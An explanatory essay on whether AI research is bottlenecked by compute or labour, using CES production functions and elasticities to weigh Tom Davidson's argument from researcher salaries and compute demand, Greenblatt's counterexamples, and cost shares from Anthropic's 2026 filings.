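# What researcher salaries and demand for compute reveal about bottlenecks in AI research

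## What does it mean for AI research to be bottlenecked by compute or by labour?

AI research is the search for better ways to build and train artificial intelligence systems. At the companies with the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, its two main inputs are research labour and compute. Research labour is the work of devising, coding and running experiments and interpreting the results, whether people or AI systems do it. Compute is computing power, which in practice comes from very large numbers of specialised chips. The companies pay their most sought-after researchers very large sums. Compute is also expensive, and the researchers keep asking for more of it. Some forecasters, including Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, infer from this that neither labour nor compute is a hard bottleneck on AI progress today.

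The strength of that inference depends on what "bottleneck" means, and people use the word for several different claims. This section first describes what researchers do with their chips, then uses a little economics to distinguish those claims.

### From an idea to a better algorithm

An algorithmic improvement is a change of method that achieves the same performance with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance, so halving the compute doubles efficiency. By one simple measure, the cost of matching OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 at predicting text, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

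Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training text came in a different order. Having the idea takes no compute. She writes the code, trains a very small model twice, once with each order, and compares the results. If the new order works better, she repeats the test at ten times the size and then at a hundred times, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. At each stage she has to judge whether the gain is real or noise, whether it is shrinking as the models grow, and whether the next test is worth the compute. The company uses the new method on a model it plans to sell only after these tests.

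Research uses labour at every step and compute mainly in the tests, but the proportions can shift. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that extra labour can stand in for extra experiments if researchers use it to design and select their experiments more carefully. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds other ways to save compute, such as running tests at a smaller scale and stopping them early. Sceptics answer that machine learning is an empirical subject, and that past a certain point thought cannot replace running large experiments.

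Research compute, or experimental compute, is the computing power used for such tests. It doesn't include compute used for final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, or for running those models to answer customers' requests, though the same chips can do all three. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running its models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute 9.6% of the $5 billion to final training runs. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Although this remainder includes more than experiments, it is about the closest measure of research compute available to outsiders.

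More recent figures divide compute spending differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use of Anthropic's own models, a sum that includes both final training runs and experiments.

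Internal use is awkward to classify because a chip that runs an AI system as a programmer or research assistant supplies labour but is counted as compute spending. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat compute for AI researchers and compute for experiments as separate inputs. It is just as important to distinguish training compute from experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that people who talk about compute usually mean training compute, but experimental compute is the kind that could be a strong complement to research labour and so hold research back.

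### What one more researcher or one more chip adds

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, and finds 50 equally useful improvements a year. If it hires one more researcher and buys no more chips, it finds 50.3. An input's *marginal product* is the extra progress from adding one unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. The new researcher's marginal product is 0.3 improvements a year. If each improvement is worth $10 million to the lab, her *marginal value* is $3 million a year, and the lab gains by hiring her if she costs less than that.

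Researchers and chips come in such different units that comparing their marginal products is of little use, so economists compare percentages. The *output elasticity* of an input is the percentage rise in the pace of progress from a 1% rise in that input alone. One more researcher increases the lab's staff by 1% and its output by 0.3 improvements, or 0.6%, so the output elasticity of labour is 0.6. Suppose 100 more chips, also a 1% increase, would add 0.2 improvements, or 0.4% of output. The output elasticity of compute is then 0.4, although a single chip adds only 0.002 of an improvement.

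Both measures describe the lab as it is now. The effect of a large change in its mix of compute and labour depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If salaries double relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about 1.6 times as many chips per researcher if σ is 0.7, twice as many if σ is 1, and four times as many if σ is 2. The inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

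A standard formula puts the pieces together, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought takes it over from models of the wider economy and applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, L is research labour, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, a figure often cited in this debate. It gives ρ = −0.3/0.7, or about −0.4.

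When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, like taxis and drivers. The scarcer input limits output, and adding more of the other has no effect. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), known as Cobb-Douglas. The output elasticities then equal the weights, whatever the mix of inputs. When σ is above 1, either input could in principle produce output without the other. Much of the argument about AI research concerns values between 0 and 1, where the inputs are imperfect complements.

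The table shows the pace of progress when labour grows and compute does not. The starting pace is 1, and the two inputs have equal weights.

| Case | σ | ρ | Pace with 2 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements | 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Imperfect complements | 0.7 | −0.43 | 1.38 | 3.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 10 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 30 |

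Apart from the perfect complements row, the rows show almost the same result when labour doubles but very different results when it grows a hundredfold. In the 0.7 row, the output elasticity of labour starts at 0.5, as it does in the two rows below, but falls to 0.12 by the time labour has grown a hundredfold. This makes it hard to predict the effect of a large increase in labour from the effect of a small one. Forethought notes that economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only a factor of about two.

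### Three claims in one word

Saying that compute is the bottleneck in AI research may mean that another researcher would add almost nothing, because every experiment she proposed would have to wait for chips. The term *hard bottleneck* best fits this situation, in which one input is so scarce that more of the other yields almost nothing. Labour could also be the scarce input, in a lab whose chips sat idle because nobody had a good experiment to run.

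They may mean, more mildly, that 1% more compute would speed up research more than 1% more labour would, which is to say that compute has the larger output elasticity. By that standard the imaginary lab, with elasticities of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for compute, is limited mainly by labour, even though its chips are clearly useful.

Or they may mean that compute sets a *ceiling* on the pace of progress. If labour grew without limit while the stock of chips stayed fixed, the pace would approach some maximum and never exceed it. In the CES formula, this happens whenever σ is below 1. We can't infer the value of either input today directly from the existence of a ceiling.

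In the formula, one of these claims can be true while another is false. With equal weights and σ at 0.7, an extra researcher and an extra chip are both useful and the two elasticities are equal, but there is a ceiling on how much adding researchers alone can speed up research. With Cobb-Douglas and a weight of 0.9 on compute, compute has much the larger elasticity and there is no ceiling, but a thousandfold increase in researchers with compute held fixed would only double the pace.

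The terminology in the literature can be confusing. Forethought uses "hard bottleneck" for any ρ below 0, which is the ceiling claim. The phrase does not mean that extra labour is worthless today.

Evidence that bears on one claim may tell us almost nothing about another. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap survey that would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would tell us a good deal about the elasticity of progress with respect to each input, but little about whether adding only one input eventually hits a ceiling. If the imaginary lab followed Cobb-Douglas, which has no such ceiling, an accurate manager would answer 52% for researchers and 32% for compute. With σ at 0.7, which implies a ceiling, the answers would be 48% and 29%. Few managers could estimate precisely enough to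 distinguish the two cases.

### Why the ceiling matters to forecasters

The ceiling hardly matters to a company deciding whom to hire next year, but it matters to forecasters because research labour may be about to grow enormously while the stock of chips does not. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what happens once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's. A single leading developer's chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. New hardware, meanwhile, takes years of manufacturing and construction.

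Those AI researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues list several frictions that might stop it, including a shortage of compute for experiments, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs.

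Whitfill and Wu work out what the loop requires. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at a speed proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is the research effort that labour and research compute produce together according to the CES formula. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Each proportional gain in A makes the next one easier if the exponent φ is above 1, and harder if it is below 1.

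Suppose AI systems can do all the labour, so that labour grows in proportion to A while research compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, effort keeps growing with labour, and growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1. Whitfill and Wu think this is possible given the existing evidence, which is rather mixed. In the Cobb-Douglas case, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so explosive growth requires φ + (1 − α)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, effort eventually stops growing because compute is fixed. Growth in A can then become explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1, which would mean that a human research team of constant size could produce explosive growth without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also suggest that it is unlikely.

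Even if a ceiling rules out endless explosive growth, it can be high enough to allow a great deal of acceleration first. Forethought calculates that with equal weights and ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is about six times the present pace. It rises steeply as ρ approaches 0.

Researchers need chips to run experiments, and the supply of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips does not. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The counterargument is that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that use some fixed fraction, perhaps 1%, of the compute in the largest current training run. A lab whose research compute equals that of the largest run can run 100 such experiments. Better algorithms do not raise that number, because they make the largest run and the experiments more efficient by the same factor.

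On the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in step with frontier training runs. They think nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they already extrapolate from very small ones and might get better at it with more research.

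## How do high salaries and requests for compute count as evidence against a hard bottleneck?

AI companies offer researchers high salaries, and their researchers ask for more compute. On the face of it, this suggests that neither compute nor labour is a hard bottleneck. If compute were a hard bottleneck, a company would gain almost nothing from one more researcher and would have no reason to offer a high salary. Researchers wouldn't ask for more chips if labour were the hard bottleneck, because they would already have more than they could use.

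Tom Davidson of Forethought made this argument in 2025, in the comments on his note about compute bottlenecks. A critic pointed out an assumption in the note's arithmetic, and Davidson justified it by citing salaries and requests for compute.

### What a forecast assumes about the present

Forethought's ceiling of about six times the present pace depends on the assumption that compute and labour are equal today in quantity and weight, which gives each an output elasticity of 0.5. A comment under Forethought's note, apparently by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, objected that this assumption is far from obvious, since either compute or labour might already be the bottleneck. The commenter thought balanced returns would be "an astonishing coincidence", given that compute has been growing much faster than labour.

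The starting point has a large effect on the forecast. Let ε stand for the output elasticity of compute today. If ρ is below 0, and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the pace of progress can rise by a factor of at most

ε^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.4, the exponent is −2.5. An elasticity of 0.5 then gives a ceiling of 5.7 times the present pace, which is Forethought's figure before rounding. An elasticity of 0.9 gives 1.3 times, and 0.1 gives 316 times. Without any idea of today's returns, a forecaster who knew ρ exactly still couldn't say whether unlimited AI labour would speed up research by a third or by a factor of hundreds.

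To illustrate the danger, the commenter imagined a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. A forecaster in that world could take ρ = −0.4, assume equal elasticities, and conclude that billions of superintelligent AI systems would make research only about four times faster than it is with Bob alone. (The formula actually gives nearly six.) That conclusion would be absurd, because the real industry, staffed by ordinary people, already works far more than six times as fast as Bob.

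The same mistake is possible in the other direction, since the formula treats the two inputs alike. Suppose AI companies had all their present staff, but one person with an abacus did all their computing. A forecaster in that world could argue, just as confidently, that modern chips would make research only a few times faster.

Davidson answered that forecasters in these two worlds would have no good reason to assume equal elasticities, because they could see which input was scarce from what companies were willing to buy. Bob can't use the compute he already has, so his employer would pay almost nothing for more of it to run experiments. In the abacus world, an additional researcher would be worth about zero because she would have nothing to run experiments on.

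Suppose the real company has 1,000 researchers of median ability who think at normal speed, and that its elasticities really are equal, with ρ at −0.4. Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of that labour. According to the formula, he makes progress about 1,900 times more slowly than the company, and the elasticity of compute in his world is about 0.025. An extra chip adds roughly 38,000 times less progress for him than for the company. A forecaster who used 0.025 instead of the company's 0.5 would find that unlimited labour could speed Bob up about 10,000-fold. In absolute terms, that is the same top speed Forethought's method gives for the real company. The formula therefore works for Bob, provided the forecaster first finds out how much an extra chip adds to his progress.

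Strictly speaking, labour would not be quite worthless even to the company with the abacus. Forethought's note gives an example, which Davidson thinks came from Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers replace the computer by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. The note adds that this won't be feasible in practice.

### From salaries to equal elasticities

Davidson's defence of his own starting point has four steps:

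1. AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries, which reflect a large marginal value.
2. Researchers want more compute, which also reflects a large marginal value.
3. So neither labour nor compute on its own strongly limits progress today.
4. So it is reasonable to assume that progress has the same elasticity with respect to each input, about 0.5.

He doubts that equal elasticities are exactly right, but he thinks they are in the right rough area.

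A company that pays a researcher $5 million a year presumably thinks she is worth at least that much, since it could choose not to hire her. Some of that value may come from things other than research, such as impressing investors, as another commenter in the thread pointed out. But even if all of it comes from research, it is an amount of money, while a hard bottleneck concerns the pace of progress. A very high salary can be consistent with a very small effect on progress if progress is valuable enough. Suppose a 1% faster pace is worth $10 billion a year to a company with 1,000 researchers. One more researcher adds 0.1% to its labour. If she speeds the company up by only 0.001%, she is still worth $10 million a year, even though the elasticity of labour is only 0.01.

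A request for compute has a different weakness as evidence: the researcher who makes it doesn't pay for the chips. The request suggests she has a use for them, but an outsider can't judge from it how good that use is, so the request alone doesn't justify the word "large".

If each input does have a substantial marginal product with the other held fixed, the third step follows from the definition of a hard bottleneck. Davidson doesn't need to assume a particular value of ρ for this, or to know how far the company could get by increasing only one input.

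But this doesn't mean the elasticities are equal, because an elasticity depends on the total amount of an input as well as on what one more unit adds. Take two hypothetical companies with 1,000 researchers each. Company A pays each researcher $1 million a year and has 500,000 GPUs, the chips most used for AI, at $20,000 a year each. It spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $10 billion on compute. Company B pays each researcher $10 million a year and has 50,000 GPUs at the same price, so it spends $10 billion on researchers and $1 billion on compute. If the last researcher and the last GPU at both companies each add exactly as much value as they cost, and doubling both inputs would double the pace of research, the elasticity of compute is 0.91 at company A and 0.09 at company B.

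Extra researchers and extra chips are valuable at both companies, so the first three steps of Davidson's argument hold at both. But if ρ is −0.4, unlimited labour would speed up company A by about 27% and company B about 400-fold. A share parameter of 0.5 lies between the two companies' values, and high salaries and requests for compute don't show that it is the right one. To choose a value, we would need figures for companies' total spending on each input and some reason to think that this spending follows marginal returns.

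Davidson sets the weight α at 0.5 and treats it as less important for his purposes than ρ. That is reasonable if the true elasticity of compute is 0.4 or 0.6, which would put the ceiling at 10 or 3.6 times the present pace, respectively, but not if the elasticity is 0.9.

### A company of slower researchers

Davidson found another of the commenter's thought experiments harder to answer. The commenter imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources that employed only aliens. Their brains worked ten times more slowly than human brains, and the best of them was roughly as good a researcher as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company might be ten times slower than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose employees were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as OpenAI's best, should perhaps be ten times faster or more. The commenter argued that it would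 be surprising if the benefits of better labour ran out at exactly the level human researchers happen to have reached.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and a year to work. SlowCorp has a week, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than the median. AutomatedCorp, which represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, has 50 years and 50 times NormalCorp's staff, all world-class. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. He infers that AutomatedCorp should be at least about ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

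Davidson replied to the example of the aliens by arguing from a view he doesn't fully share, that progress depends on labour and on the number of near-frontier experiments. On that view, the aliens have far more compute than they can use because they don't have time to write the code for the experiments, so they would never ask for more chips. Human researchers do ask for more, so they are not in the aliens' position. It may be an odd coincidence that extra labour helps up to about the human level and not much beyond it, but the demand for compute would be evidence that this is true.

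He then partly took this back, conceding that more compute would probably still help the aliens, since they could search automatically through many designs or run all their experiments at large scale. Evolution produced intelligence with a lot of trial and error and hardly any thought. Davidson called the aliens probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier view, but he didn't think it was decisive, because someone who holds that view could insist that more compute would be useless to the aliens.

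Under the CES formula, both sides' intuitions can be partly right. With ρ at −0.4 and equal elasticities today, cutting labour to a hundredth makes progress about 25 times slower, while multiplying it by a hundred makes progress only 3.9 times faster. So one can consistently believe that slow, weak researchers would cripple a company and that fast, brilliant ones would help it only moderately. With labour cut to a hundredth, the company's compute elasticity would be 0.14. More chips would still help, but 1% more compute would speed up its progress only about a quarter as much, in percentage terms, as it would at the real company.

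That counts against Davidson's original use of the evidence. If the aliens would also ask for chips, we can't conclude that human researchers are in a different position just because they ask for them. The strength of the demand could show a difference, such as how much other spending a company would give up for the next thousand chips.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider a reason why the present might be special. A company that budgets sensibly will tend towards a balance where an extra dollar brings the same gain whether it is spent on compute or salaries. From that balance, a large cut to one input can do much more harm than an equally large increase does good. They compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest and a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. On this account, the present is special because companies have chosen a mix of inputs that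 suits the labour available to them, rather than by coincidence.

Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference. He argues that the industry has used vastly different amounts of compute over the past decade or so without either compute or researchers becoming useless. He also argues that companies can't hire people who are much better or think much faster at any salary, so they haven't adjusted the speed and talent of their researchers to the right level. The second point doesn't fully answer the wheat example. A farmer can't control how much rain falls, but he can choose how much land to sow, and a company can likewise choose how much compute to buy for the researchers it can hire. If it chooses well, the two inputs will be in balance whatever the level of human talent.

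### Inputs that a company buys together

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a researcher's salary measures what she would add if the company's compute stayed the same. But a company that hires a researcher presumably plans to give her some chips too, in which case its offer reflects what she and the chips would achieve together.

Economists call this joint demand, and the classic analysis is Alfred Marshall's. A cutler will pay for both blades and handles, although neither makes a knife without the other. Marshall calculated the most a buyer will pay for one input by subtracting the cost of the other inputs from the value of the finished product.

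In AI research, the subtraction can yield a very high salary for someone who would produce nothing on her own. Suppose each researcher needs exactly 100 GPUs, which cost $20,000 a year each, or $2 million in total. Together they produce research worth $10 million a year, and neither produces anything without the other. The company will pay up to $8 million for the researcher. If it can hire her for $5 million, it will pay up to $5 million for the GPUs, which is two and a half times their price. An observer would therefore see strong demand for both inputs even though they are perfect complements.

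The table compares this company with one where labour has an elasticity of 0.6 and compute 0.4. Both start with 100 GPUs per researcher and produce research worth $10 million per researcher.

| What the company adds | Extra value per year, perfect complements | Extra value per year, elasticities of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and 100 GPUs | $10 million | $10 million |
| A researcher but no GPUs | $0 | $6 million |
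| 100 GPUs but no researcher | $0 | $4 million |

Either company would pay $5 million for a researcher and $2 million for her GPUs, so outsiders who saw only that transaction couldn't tell which company had made it. The companies differ in how much they would pay for one input while the other stayed fixed, and Davidson's third step depends on that.

The objection is serious, but it explains high salaries and requests for compute better separately than together. Suppose the researchers at the perfect-complements company have only 60 GPUs each. They will ask for more, but the company has no reason to hire anybody, because any GPUs it could buy for a new researcher would do just as much good if it gave them to its current ones. Now suppose each researcher has the full 100 GPUs. A new researcher with 100 more is worth paying for, but nobody already on the staff could use another GPU. The company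 should therefore never bid for new researchers while its current ones lack GPUs.

AI companies seem to pay researchers high salaries while also wanting more compute, and this is the best support for Davidson's argument. But a hard bottleneck could also produce this pattern. Chips take time to arrive, so a company that is short of compute this year might make enormous offers to researchers it needs for a data centre that opens next year. Large companies are also uneven, so one team may have more experiments than it can run while another has spare chips and a vacancy. Neither explanation seems far-fetched in an industry whose stock of compute is growing quickly.

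### Evidence with one input held fixed

When a researcher who already has a job asks for another thousand GPUs, the number of researchers doesn't change, so her request is fairly good evidence of what more compute would add to existing labour. If such requests are common, and the researchers have sensible uses in mind, labour is not a hard bottleneck. But researchers would make the same requests, more urgently, if compute were a hard bottleneck, so they don't rule that out. Evidence against a hard bottleneck in compute has to come from what companies will pay for more labour without extra chips.

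The pay companies offer to keep staff looks like promising evidence of what labour is worth when compute is fixed. When a researcher leaves for a rival, her GPUs stay behind, so a company that pays to keep her shows what her labour is worth to it with its compute unchanged. According to *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, an essay on the investor Elad Gil's blog, Meta's bidding for the best-regarded researchers drove up pay throughout the industry, and between 50 and a few hundred people across all the AI labs received huge sums.

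A company can lose much more when a researcher leaves than it would gain by hiring another. At the perfect-complements company, a resignation leaves 100 GPUs idle. The company has already paid for them, so it loses the full $10 million of research and would pay up to that amount to prevent the resignation. It would pay nothing for an additional researcher without more GPUs. Pay rises that keep people from leaving therefore show that the company has no researchers to spare, but they don't show that more researchers would speed it up.

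Pay differences between researchers may be more informative. Suppose a company would give either of two candidates the same 100 GPUs, but offers one $1 million and the other $10 million. The cost of the chips can't explain the difference, so the company evidently expects the better-paid researcher to get far more out of the same compute, perhaps by choosing better experiments or noticing sooner when one has failed. The bidding Meta started for a small number of highly regarded people looks more like this than like a general shortage of staff.

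This comparison could mislead in two ways. The star may receive many more GPUs than her colleague, in which case the problem of joint demand returns. Or the company may gain a great deal from better researchers and very little from more of them. A laboratory where everyone waits for chips could benefit greatly from replacing an average researcher with a brilliant one, yet have no use for a second average one. This would be a bigger problem for forecasts that AI will supply a huge number of merely competent researchers than for forecasts that AI researchers will be better than the best people. Forethought's note similarly objects that economists' estimates of ρ reflect changes in the number of workers and leave out the possibility that workers become smarter or think faster.

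A company could test this more directly by offering its team leaders either another researcher, with no new chips, or some extra compute. A leader whose people were all waiting for chips would choose even a small amount of compute. A leader who could use either well would ask how many GPUs were on offer, and the number at which she switched from the researcher to the compute would show how much compute the researcher was worth.

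## What do AI companies spend on researchers and compute, and what elasticities does the spending imply?

A company's total spending on researchers and compute is more informative than its highest salaries. If the company chooses the mix of inputs that minimizes the cost of its research, then under one further assumption, each input's share of the research budget equals its output elasticity. A company that spent 40% of the budget on staff and 60% on compute would have elasticities of 0.4 and 0.6. A forecaster could then replace Davidson's assumed 0.5 with a number from company accounts.

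Cunningham and colleagues derive this result for AI research and use it throughout their estimates. The reasoning is simple, but the spending figures are harder to find, and the estimates change a lot depending on what counts as research.

### From cost shares to elasticities

The imaginary lab described earlier has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips, and makes 50 improvements a year. One more researcher would add 0.3 improvements, and one more chip would add 0.002. If a researcher costs $3 million a year and a chip costs $20,000, an extra million dollars would pay for a third of a researcher or 50 chips. Either would add 0.1 improvements, so the lab can't do better by moving money between researchers and chips.

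If researchers instead cost only $1 million each, a million dollars of labour would add 0.3 improvements, while a million dollars of chips would still add only 0.1. The lab should therefore move some of its spending from chips to researchers. Each new researcher would have fewer chips to work with and would add less than the one before, while each remaining chip would add more. The lab should stop when another million dollars would add the same amount whether spent on labour or chips.

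To derive the general result, let w be the yearly cost of a researcher, r the yearly cost of a chip, L the number of researchers, K the number of chips, and Y the pace of progress. MP stands for marginal product.

1. At the lowest cost, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of progress, so MP_L / w = MP_K / r.
2. Let μ be the cost of one more unit of progress. Then w = μ × MP_L and r = μ × MP_K. In the imaginary lab, μ is $10 million per improvement.
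3. Total spending on researchers is therefore wL = μ × MP_L × L, and total spending on chips is rK = μ × MP_K × K.
4. Labour's cost share is wL / (wL + rK). Since μ appears in every term, it cancels, which leaves MP_L × L / (MP_L × L + MP_K × K).
5. The output elasticity of labour, ε_L, is MP_L × L / Y. Dividing everything in step 4 by Y gives a cost share of ε_L / (ε_L + ε_K).
6. Under constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles the output, the two elasticities add up to 1. Labour's cost share then equals ε_L.

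The imaginary lab spends $300 million on researchers and $200 million on chips. Its cost shares are 60% and 40%, and its elasticities are 0.6 and 0.4.

Because μ cancels, we don't need to know what progress is worth to the company, as we would if we judged a researcher's effect on progress from her salary alone.

But the same cancellation means that cost shares reveal only relative elasticities. Suppose that doubling both researchers and compute made the lab only 1.5 times as fast, because its teams often duplicated one another's work. It would still spend 60% on labour and 40% on compute, but its elasticities would be about 0.35 and 0.23. We could learn from its accounts that the elasticity for labour is 1.5 times that for compute, but not how much faster the lab would be if it doubled both.

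Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by separating research effort from its effect on progress. They define effort so that doubling every input doubles it, which makes constant returns true by definition. They then estimate the effect of effort on progress from growth rates. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year and assume that research effort has too, which gives a ratio of 1. The assumption about effort hardly depends on the cost shares, since staff and chips have both grown at roughly that rate. However, the ratio also reflects whether old discoveries make new ones harder to find, so it doesn't measure the immediate gain from doubling a company's staff and chips.

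A more serious limit of the derivation is that cost shares can't rule out a hard bottleneck. At the perfect-complements company from the previous section, which pays $5 million for a researcher and $2 million for her GPUs, labour's cost share is 71%, yet an extra researcher alone adds nothing. Step 1 fails there because adding a researcher and losing one have very different effects, so labour has no single marginal product. We can use cost shares to compare the two inputs if we already have some other reason to think that each is useful by itself.

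Companies may also fail to minimise costs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares would still reflect what the company believes about marginal products. If managers think that chips are twice as productive as they really are, they will buy too many, and the cost shares will reflect that mistaken belief. Managers' beliefs are still useful evidence, because managers see the results of experiments that outsiders never hear about.

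A company's spending can reflect what it believes about the value of labour, even if that belief is mistaken. Spending is a worse guide to those beliefs when the company can't hire as many people as it wants. A lab that would hire another 500 people at its usual salaries, but can't find them, values labour more than its spending suggests.

### What the accounts contain

Until late 2026, outsiders had to base this calculation on leaks and guesses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gave them better figures for one company. Auditors check the full-year figures in such a filing, but usually not the part-year ones.

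OpenAI has no public equivalent, and it has put off its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. But its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had $34 billion of costs against $13.07 billion of revenue, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. We can't calculate a cost share from the Microsoft total because it doesn't separate research from serving customers.

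Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The company has accepted a loss to get more compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the third-quarter loss to compute that Anthropic took on for a short term, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

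Anthropic's workforce has also grown quickly, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to figures from the filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It grew about 2.7 times a year, within the two to three times that Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading AI companies in earlier years. Anthropic's personnel costs were $1.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier, and $4.8 billion over nine months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

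To calculate a cost share, we need the research part of the compute and personnel bills. The first half of 2026 is the best period to use because Tom's Hardware has split the compute bill for those six months. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and its own use of its AI model, Claude, about five times as much as in the first half of 2025. Personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were about $3.1 billion, which is TechRadar's nine-month total minus the third quarter.

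If every employee were a researcher and all of the $5.93 billion were research compute, labour's cost share would be 34%. But much of the staff's pay is in shares, so the result depends heavily on how one treats them. TechRadar puts stock at nearly two-thirds of personnel costs in the third quarter. Anthropic also had not yet recorded the cost of its restricted stock units, a type of share award. According to IBTimes UK, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for them if it had completed its share sale on 30 June.

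| Labour costs counted, first half of 2026 | Amount | Labour's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits without stock, if stock made up the same fraction as in the third quarter | $1.1 billion | 16% | 84% |
| Personnel costs as recorded | $3.1 billion | 34% | 66% |
| Recorded costs plus the unrecorded share awards | $6.0 billion | 50% | 50% |

Labour's share in the last row is probably too high, because the $2.9 billion is a cumulative sum and may include work that employees did before 2026. All three rows also include pay for salespeople, lawyers and everyone else on the payroll. If research staff received half of the recorded $3.1 billion, their share would be 21%. The compute figure includes final training runs, but removing a tenth of it to account for them would raise labour's share only from 34% to 37%. The compute figure also includes Claude's work as a programmer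 and research assistant, which belongs with labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on such work.

The treatment of stock matters because the derivation requires the price that the company faces when it decides whether to hire, and stock has no single price. The filing contains an example, although it concerns an executive. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received 1.7 million restricted stock units, which the company valued at $9.26 million. By the end of the year they were worth around $30.3 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their value roughly tripled because the share price rose, not because the company had decided that his work was worth more.

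Options show the same effect on a far larger scale. IBTimes UK reports that holders of Anthropic's outstanding stock options could buy shares at an average of $2.89 each, and that on 30 June the options were worth $98.2 billion more than the cost of exercising them. That sum is largely a windfall from earlier grants, so counting it as a year's labour costs would make compute spending look misleadingly small by comparison. It is also weak evidence of what Anthropic thought an additional researcher would contribute.

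Stock awards not yet recorded as costs may be a better guide, and they suggest that labour has become more expensive. At the end of June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of restricted stock costs left to record, over an average of about 2.1 years. That is about $11 billion a year if spread evenly, compared with recorded personnel costs running at just under $7 billion a year in the third quarter. Labour's share of spending could therefore jump after the listing without any change in how Anthropic does research.

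### Typical pay and record offers

The average Anthropic employee cost the company about $322,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million at a yearly rate. This overstates average take-home pay, according to TechRadar, because it includes payroll taxes and benefits as well as stock. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic tend to earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Junior researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000.

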